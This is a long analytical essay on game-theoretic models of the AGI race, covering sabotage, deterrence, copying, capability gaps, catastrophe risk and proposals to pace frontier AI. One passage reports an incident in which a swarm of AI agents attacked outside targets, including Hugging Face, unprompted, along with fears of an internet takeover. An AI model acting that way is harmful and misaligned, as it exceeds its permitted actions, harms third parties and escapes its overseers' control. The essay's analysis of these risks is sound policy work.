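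Philip Root's models give sabotage a larger role. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat of sabotage will be enough, but in the one-shot game in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the United States and China sabotage each other. The game is a prisoner's dilemma in which both would grow fastest by cooperating, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. Root then adds "wonder weapons" (which an AGI breakthrough might bring), repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the contest less stable. In the earlier RAND model, by contrast, repetition could sustain restraint. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes shared dangers, such as misaligned AI.

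The race of Armstrong and his co-authors can show how sabotage changes the leader's problem. The extension here is not from any of these papers. Let v be the value to each side of a world without AGI. Sabotage costs the follower k and stops the leader's project with probability q. If it fails, the leader wins as before. The follower's sabotage payoff is

qv + (1 − q)(1 − b)s − k,

and losing is at least as good when

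(1 − b)s ≥ v − k/q.

The leader has to keep its safety below Δ/b to prevent racing and above (v − k/q)/(1 − b) to prevent sabotage. With b = 0.5, v = 0.4, q = 0.5 and k = 0.05, preventing sabotage requires safety above 0.6. If the gap Δ is 0.25, preventing racing requires safety below 0.5, so no level of safety prevents both.

| Leader's safety | Losing payoff | Racing payoff | Sabotage payoff | Follower's response |
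|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.225 | sabotages |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.275 | sabotages |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | races |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.35 | races |

Without sabotage, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.5 and win. When the follower can sabotage, no safety level deters it from both racing and attacking. A leader that moves fast enough to stay ahead makes its AGI so dangerous that the follower would rather attack, while one that slows down enough to prevent an attack gets overtaken. If the gap between them were 0.4, any safety level from 0.6 to 0.8 would deter both.

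Greater enmity raises the minimum and lowers the maximum. Once b is above 0.7 in this example, even total safety won't prevent an attack, because the follower cares more about who wins than about how careful the winner is.

### Would the threat of sabotage stop a race?

MAIM is meant to deter the leader from trying to build AGI. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that it would, because a country that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys. The example supports their argument. If neither side builds AGI, the leader gets 0.4. If the leader goes ahead with safety 0.5 and the follower attacks, the leader has an even chance of getting 0.4 or 0.5, for an average of 0.45. Going ahead is therefore better for the leader unless a successful attack lowers its payoff by more than a further 0.1.

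Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which leaves less for research, and it would take rising interference as a warning of worse to come. They also doubt that any state would continue once it expected such a response. This is a good case for using sabotage to slow a race but a weaker one for stability, because the warning works only if the follower is willing to escalate.

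Wildeford and Delaney question that willingness in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, because the leader can threaten to retaliate. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM relies on pre-emption, so it doesn't depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out an attack. But the saboteur still has reason to fear retaliation. In the formula, that fear raises k, and if k reaches 0.2 the follower never attacks.

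The critics also ask what would trigger an attack. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney see no obvious point at which China should act. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as the trigger. They add that a vague threshold can also deter, since no rival has taken down the American power grid to test how the United States would respond. Another critic, David Abecassis, fears that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to react, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take months to years. Even then, rivals may find it hard to tell when the threshold has been crossed if developers automate their research gradually.

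The objection about poor visibility is harder to answer. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that the proposal assumes a level of progress that rivals can detect and stop in time, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) finds that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that bad information makes conflict more likely, but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence. They're right that rejecting MAIM wouldn't remove the temptation to attack. But for deterrence to work, stopping has to make the leader safer from attack. If the leader expects to be attacked even after it stops, because nobody can verify that it has, it gains nothing by stopping.

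Leaders can also protect their projects. If better security cut the chance of successful sabotage from 0.5 to 0.2, the minimum safety level in the example would fall from 0.6 to 0.3, and the leader could again win with a safety level of 0.5. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid this kind of hardening, and would treat it as evidence of hostile intent. *Against racing to AGI*, which favours deterrence, argues that if projects became immune to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. A follower that sees the leader building defences also has a reason to attack before they are finished. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In the model, this means improving the payoff from losing.

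### Copying the leader

A follower can also save time by copying the leader. It can read published methods, steal a model, or use *distillation*, which means training its own model on a stronger model's outputs. Copying makes racing easier, and it may also make losing less harmful if the loser can copy the winner's AGI afterwards.

In the race of Armstrong and his co-authors, suppose copying closes a share c of the gap during the race and later recovers a share r of what the loser would have missed. The highest safety level that deters the follower changes from Δ/b to

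(1 − c)Δ / ((1 − r)b).

The leader can be more careful if r is larger than c, and has to be less careful if r is smaller. With the usual gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the limit is 0.6. If copying closes a fifth of the gap (c = 0.2) but does nothing for a loser (r = 0), the limit falls to 0.48. If copying also recovers two fifths of what the loser would have missed (r = 0.4), the limit rises to 0.8.

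Currie's speed-and-safety model has no head start to close, so copying would lower μ2, the follower's price for computing power. At the baseline this has little effect. If μ2 drops from 1.6 to 1.2 and the leader spends 4 per cent of its output on capability, the follower saves 1.6 per cent of its output a year when it matches the leader's speed. That saving is worth less to it than a tenth of a percentage point of survival. A small fall in enmity has a much larger effect. If the follower would have a 50 per cent chance of survival by racing, lowering enmity, b, from 0.3 to 0.25 cuts the survival probability that the leader must provide from 71 to 67 per cent.

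Costs matter more in the hand-solved grid. Even there, if the follower's cost at medium speed fell from 15 to 11, raising the value of losing from 75 to 76 would restore deterrence.

Copying is also better at catching up than at overtaking, as Gan shows with a simple model. The follower's own research adds progress at a rate a, and copying closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap each month. If the leader stops when the gap is G, the follower catches up after

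ln(1 + δG/a)/δ

months. Copying slows down as the gap closes, because less is left to copy, and the last stretch depends on the follower's own research. Gan assumes that the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. For both to be true, about 80 per cent of the follower's progress must come from copying. With a lead of four or eight months instead of six, the figure would be 94 or 58 per cent. These shares follow from the assumed times, and nobody has measured them directly.

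In Gan's fuller simulation, where progress accelerates, the follower's own research runs at 13 per cent of the leader's full speed when both have the same capability. The leader can therefore stay ahead while devoting less than 1 per cent of its computing power to capability research, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. Once the follower overtakes the leader, it also has nobody to copy. If the leader pauses for three years, the follower passes it after one year, but the leader is still first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, less than four months after restarting.

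Copying therefore seems more useful to a loser than to a challenger, but a narrow gap can itself be dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader, which copying could allow it to do.

The answer also depends on whether the loser could still copy the winner's models after the race. Distillation requires access to the stronger model's outputs, and a winner could keep its AGI to itself. In that case, copying would narrow the gap during the race but give the loser nothing afterwards, which would make a challenge hardest to deter. A promise to share the AGI later has the same weakness as a promise to pay. Theft doesn't depend on the winner's goodwill, and Wildeford and Delaney think that stolen models could keep China competitive even if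 its own industry fell behind. Hendrycks and Khoja expect automated research to extend the winner's lead too quickly for that. If they are right, followers have good reason to fear losing, and copying mainly makes them harder to deter.

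## How well do these models fit the present AI race?

Most of the worked examples above use round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. Applying the models to real developers requires values for the capability gap, enmity and the risk of catastrophe, which are all hard to measure.

### How wide is the gap?

Currie's speed-and-safety model assumes that China pays 1.6 times as much as the United States for the same computing power. According to Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's "GPU cluster performance", a measure of how well large groups of AI chips work together, and China had 15 per cent. That five-to-one ratio depends on how much each country spent as well as the price it paid, so it would fit the model's assumption if the United States had spent about three times as much as China. The figures are also a year and a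 half old, and the industry changes quickly.

The follower's exact costs matter little, because cost barely deters it in Currie's model. Even if the follower paid five times the leader's price, matching a leader that spends 4 per cent of its output would take 20 per cent of the follower's own. With the values used earlier, that loss matters less to the follower than a quarter of a percentage point in its chance of survival. The leader's spending in the model is at least realistic. Connor Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* cites a projection that AI capital spending could reach 2.5 per cent of US output next year, though much of that will serve customers.

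Armstrong and his co-authors measure the gap in units of safety, so the lead's importance depends on its length relative to the time it takes to make AGI safe. People disagree widely about that time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the US lead over China is much shorter than that.

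Suppose that safety rises steadily with delay, enmity is 0.5 and the United States is six months ahead, as Gan assumed in the two-country simulation.

| Delay needed for total safety | Gap Δ | Leader's best choice | Survival probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5 | deters with total safety | 1 |
| 2 years | 0.25 | deters with safety 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 years | 0.1 | concedes | 0.9, or 0.2 if it insists on winning |

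The same six-month lead is ample in the first row and almost useless in the last. Measuring the lead more accurately would therefore be less useful than learning more about how long safety work takes.

Dave Karpf judges in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic is currently winning among American companies, partly because it has had two profitable quarters in a row. But profits are an uncertain guide to which company could build AGI first. Released models are also an uncertain guide if developers have unreleased models that are stronger.

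### What would losing cost?

Enmity depends largely on whether the winner's lead would last. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Tobias Sytsma (2026) models two economies, one with a head start of 3 to 24 months. Copying tends to close the gap. But better AI is used more widely, which generates data that improve it further, and the extra income pays for more hardware. If these feedbacks are stronger than the forces that close the gap, the leader keeps pulling further ahead, which Sytsma calls a decisive economic advantage.

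Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions. The two economies converge in 20 to 24 per cent of them, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly capital adjusts. In 39 to 62 per cent, the leader becomes at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. In the rest, the gap grows slowly, and the leader is on average about 30 per cent richer after 20 years.

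These shares depend on the ranges that Sytsma chose, so they are not odds. In 96 per cent of the hundredfold cases, a lead in technology widens by itself, as it might if AI built better AI. Sytsma draws the strength of this effect uniformly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so it is positive in about five eighths of all runs. Nearly 80 per cent of the positive runs should reach a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the rest. Amodei writes that AI has been helping to build its successors since roughly the summer of 2026. But this is happening at several companies, and Sytsma's highest value assumes that only the leader has automated its research.

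We still have to convert the income gap into enmity, b. Suppose the loser's income doubles. If the winner ends up 1.3 times as rich as the loser, the loser gains 1 and the winner gains 1.6, so b is about 0.38. If the winner ends up 100 times as rich, b is above 0.99. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of utility, b is about 0.27 in the first case and 0.87 in the second. With a gap Δ of 0.3, the leader can then be completely safe if b is 0.27, but is limited to a safety level of 0.34 if b is 0.87.

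*Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives reasons to expect lower values. It argues that winning the race does not guarantee economic, social or military benefits. AI will probably bring some decisive advantages, but bottlenecks and an adversary's countermeasures will limit them, and the winner's lead may be too small and short-lived to produce many. Stefan Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) likewise objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without showing how a slightly better model would lead to military domination.

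This disagreement is partly about how long a lead lasts and partly about what the winner would do with it. Sytsma's model covers only how long the lead lasts. It also leaves out misaligned AI, misuse and loss of control, so it describes what the loser would lose if the winner's AGI worked as intended.

Gan's model of three competing labs assumes that the winner ends up with four times as much as each loser, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.75. A company's staff and shareholders might well see the stakes that way, but as citizens they would share in most of the wider benefits and dangers whichever company won.

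### How dangerous do modellers think AGI is?

The assumed probability of catastrophe ranges from a few per cent to 90 per cent. Gan uses 75 per cent if labs go at full speed, a judgment by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland belongs to. Gan's lower case uses 25 per cent, which a team of forecasters gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 per cent. Roussel and colleagues used 15 per cent for a country that races and wins, and Currie used 90 per cent for a developer that spends nothing on safety.

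These figures are answers to different questions, so they conflict less than they appear to. A researcher who expects developers to be careful could give 5 per cent overall and a much higher figure for a reckless race. The second figure is the relevant one for a race model, but surveys rarely provide it.

The choice of risk estimate also affects whether a model's assumptions are consistent with each other. Gan assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research. In the model, this can't be an equilibrium if the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent, however strong the competition. Anyone using the survey medians as the risk of a full-speed race would therefore have to change other inputs too.

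Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the probability of disaster from building AI depends on developers' choices and is not fixed. The models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Currie also make the risk depend on developers' choices, but in the model of Roussel and colleagues, a country that races cannot choose to do so more carefully.

### The calls to pace the frontier

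In June 2026, OpenAI argued that no single lab should decide the pace of AI development and that democratic governments must set the rules. A day later, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Amodei's September essay went further, citing both the speed at which AI was improving AI and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets, including the AI platform Hugging Face, without being asked to. Amodei feared that a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

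The essay proposes three steps. First, each company admits outside evaluators who work inside it much as employees do. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. According to Martin, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within 24 hours.

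Agreement in public doesn't show that a company will slow down. Martin thinks the companies see a prisoner's dilemma, in which none wants to slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage. Fudenberg and Koh's theory of pacing suggests, more hopefully, that if the danger is moderate, firms may race only because each expects the others to. Statements like these could then change those expectations, but they will change nothing if the firms think the danger is small.

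Others objected that the rival to worry about was abroad. Elliot Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argued that Anthropic's plan to slow down would help China. Chinese critics also opposed the plan, and China called it a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Karpf accepted that commercial racing makes the dangers worse but argued that the industry, and especially the leading company, shouldn't regulate itself.

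On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing the frontier to projects that include alignment (Hugo Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve future ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days (Michael Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*).

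This is the closest real case to a leader visibly committing to more caution, but it is a weak test of the models. The delay is short, the company can reverse it, and its rivals have had only days to respond. The gap between 14 days and 60 is consistent with a company that would go more slowly if its competitors had to as well.

AI shares fell after the September statements, which might have slowed the whole industry. But Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent on news of its own delay, which didn't affect the models it already sells. Although one day's trading is weak evidence, it suggests that a short delay can harm a company less than the race models assume.

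Amodei's strategy also relies on an effect that most of these models leave out. In what Amodei calls a "race to the top", companies benefit from being careful because it attracts staff and customers, and rivals copy their practices to compete. Amodei argues that a company has more influence on its rivals when it leads, though being ahead also speeds up the field. If the effect is strong, a leader's caution won't necessarily prompt rivals to try to overtake it. Most of the evidence for the effect is Amodei's own account of recruiting, and it is easier to see how rivals would copy a testing method than a delay of several years.

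### What happens if one lab slows down?

Gan's model gives the most detailed estimate of what one company's restraint could achieve. Three equal labs go through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research. A lab that reaches the end of this period earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three.

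Going more slowly gives safety research more time. Gan expresses each side's willingness to wait as a hurdle, the reduction in hazard that would make another month of delay worthwhile. Hazard here means the monthly risks of catastrophe added together. A common rule for all the labs has a hurdle of r, the monthly discount rate. A lab that chooses for itself has a hurdle of

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the labs' total value. The first term is larger than r because a lab that slows down alone removes only one Nth of the hazard that all of them would remove together. The second term is the pull of the prize.

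With three labs, r at 0.25 per cent, κ at 7.5 per cent and π at one half, the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent. A racing lab therefore accepts a month's delay only if it gains 33 times as much safety as would justify that delay under a common rule. The racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and a 6 per cent chance under the best common rule.

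The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions, as is the 50 per cent of computing power that racing labs devote to capability research. Gan then chooses κ so that the labs would want to race at that speed. The model therefore shows how strong competition must be if labs race this fast, and how far they would slow if a rule bound them all. It can't show that labs actually race at that speed. The results are also sensitive to κ, which nobody has measured. If the contest were half as decisive, racing would take 29 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 per cent. If it were twice as decisive, labs would put all the computing power they could into research and finish in under 15 months, with an 81 per cent chance of catastrophe.

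Gan next makes one lab commit to a lower research share and lets the other two respond. This has the form of a leader-follower model, except that Gan sets the leader's choice instead of finding the best one for the leader. The values in the last column come from Gan's payoff formula and do not appear in the paper.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe if one lab slows | Catastrophe if all slow as much | Change in the restrained lab's own payoff |
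|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% | none |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 1–2% lower |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 4% lower |
| 0.06% (the best common rule) | 35% | 57% | 6% | 21% lower |

Restraint by one lab achieves between 27 and 30 per cent of what a common rule would. Its rivals slow down too, but only part of the way, whereas the follower in the race of Armstrong and colleagues sees a chance to overtake. If the lab held back only very slightly, its rivals wouldn't slow down at all, because Gan's baseline is exactly at the point where rivals switch from slowing down to speeding up in response. With a smaller prize, they would speed up.

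The last column is more encouraging than Gan's summary. A lab that cuts its research share from 50 to 10 per cent loses almost nothing, because a better chance of survival makes up for most of its lost chance at the prize. Its rivals' payoffs rise by about 40 per cent. Even a modest concern for everyone else would therefore lead a lab to volunteer, though self-interest alone would not. This depends on the high assumed risk, since a lab that thought the danger smaller would expect less in return for its restraint.

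The model also has no Chinese lab. The United States can stretch its takeoff to 69 months only if nobody else would finish first. If a common rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, even the best such rule would leave a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

### The White House Accord

Gan also uses the model to assess the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, form internal teams to check these controls, hire outside auditors or evaluators, and have independent board committees oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of AI development.

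Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from going faster. In the model, the accord can reduce risk only by improving safety work. If audits made safety research more productive, labs would respond by racing faster, which would cancel 26 to 34 per cent of the safety gain. Making the accord's four measures law would not solve this problem.

The conclusion about speed seems right for the accord alone. But auditors could reveal hidden progress, which would make a later limit on speed easier to enforce, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest. Rivals or a regulator would need access to the auditors' findings for this to work, and the accord doesn't require companies to publish them.

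### How people and language models race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Domingos and Han, provides more direct evidence about behaviour. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026).

Two players choose safe or unsafe development in each round, without seeing each other's choice until both have chosen. Safe development moves a player forward by 1 and unsafe development by 1.5. Against a safe opponent, a safe player earns 1 that round and an unsafe player earns 2.4. Against an unsafe opponent, a safe player earns 0.6 and an unsafe player earns 2. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end wins 100, or the two split it if they are level.

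Only the winner, or both players if they tie, can then suffer a setback that wipes out all earnings. The chance of a setback is the maximum risk, set at 10, 60 or 90 per cent, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player was unsafe.

These rules make a small lead very valuable. In a nine-round race where both players are always safe, each gets 59. If one player is unsafe once, that player wins outright and expects about 103 when the maximum risk is 60 per cent, or 99 when the maximum is 90 per cent. The other gets 8.6. These payoffs may help explain why raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no clear difference to people's choices. In further analyses, a player's own first move did help predict later unsafe choices.

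Pham and colleagues tested seven language models in races of two to five players, after first checking whether the models understood the game. Models could recall the rules well and still lose track of the state of the race or miscalculate expected payoffs. Giving them the correct arithmetic or changing the answer labels could change how they later played, even though the game was the same. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe play reacted differently to risk and to being ahead or behind, and adding competitors had no consistent effect. Simulated races between language models are therefore poor evidence of how companies or governments would behave.

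Neither study tests a leader-follower model. Players move simultaneously in each round, so no player can commit to a course and let the other respond. The experiments also leave out the main reason to accept losing in the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Currie, which is that the loser benefits from the winner's caution. They are better evidence of how quickly restraint breaks down when a narrow lead decides the whole outcome.

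### Should the leader try to widen its lead?

Currie advises withholding advanced chips from China and reducing enmity. Anthropic also argues that democracies should protect their lead in computing power and avoid making it easier for China to catch up. Amodei wants to keep export controls while seeking agreements on safety.

In the simplest race, the leader's safety limit is Δ/b, the gap divided by enmity, so a wider gap raises the limit only if enmity rises proportionally less. Suppose controls raise Δ from 0.3 to 0.36. If b stays at 0.5, the limit rises from 0.6 to 0.72, but if the controls also raise b to 0.65, the limit falls to 0.55. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the view behind the controls, that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins and uses the advantage for strategic gain. A government that treats the race this way may persuade its rival to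 do the same. Bauschard asks how China would react to an overwhelming American lead, and one possible reaction is sabotage.

The advice also assumes that the leader would spend a longer lead on safety. A single national project might, but the United States has several competing companies. In Gan's model, three companies race through the takeoff period even without a foreign rival. The US companies would use up a longer national lead competing with each other unless a common rule stopped them. Export controls and a domestic speed limit therefore work better together, and the case for controls as a safety measure is much weaker without the limit.

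Reducing enmity avoids the risk of provoking a rival, but the follower has to believe that it would share in the gains. CSET lists cooperation, with supply chains spread across partners and rewards widely shared, among the ways to turn AI into real benefits. Sytsma's results show that the promise of shared gains may be hard to believe. A follower can do much more to limit the leader's dominance while the economic gap is still small, so a follower that doubts the promise has reason to act early. A partial reduction in enmity can still help. At a gap of 0.3, lowering b from 0.6 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety limit from 0.5 to 0.6.

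Other proposals try to end the race instead of winning it safely. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* starts with a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier models, which a government might enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. Gan finds that labs would also slow to the coordinated pace if each published its capability findings immediately, since none could then get ahead. Publishing would give up the leader's advantage, and it would also help foreign rivals. The Toda Peace Institute argues that governance must extend beyond a coalition of democracies, and proposes a United Nations process on verifying limits on frontier AI.

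Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. The leader in these models similarly chooses the safest option that still keeps the follower behind. To do this, it must know the highest level of safety that meets that condition. In the first worked example, exceeding that level by just 0.01 reduced the leader's payoff by about three quarters, and estimates of the real gap, enmity and risk are far less precise than that.
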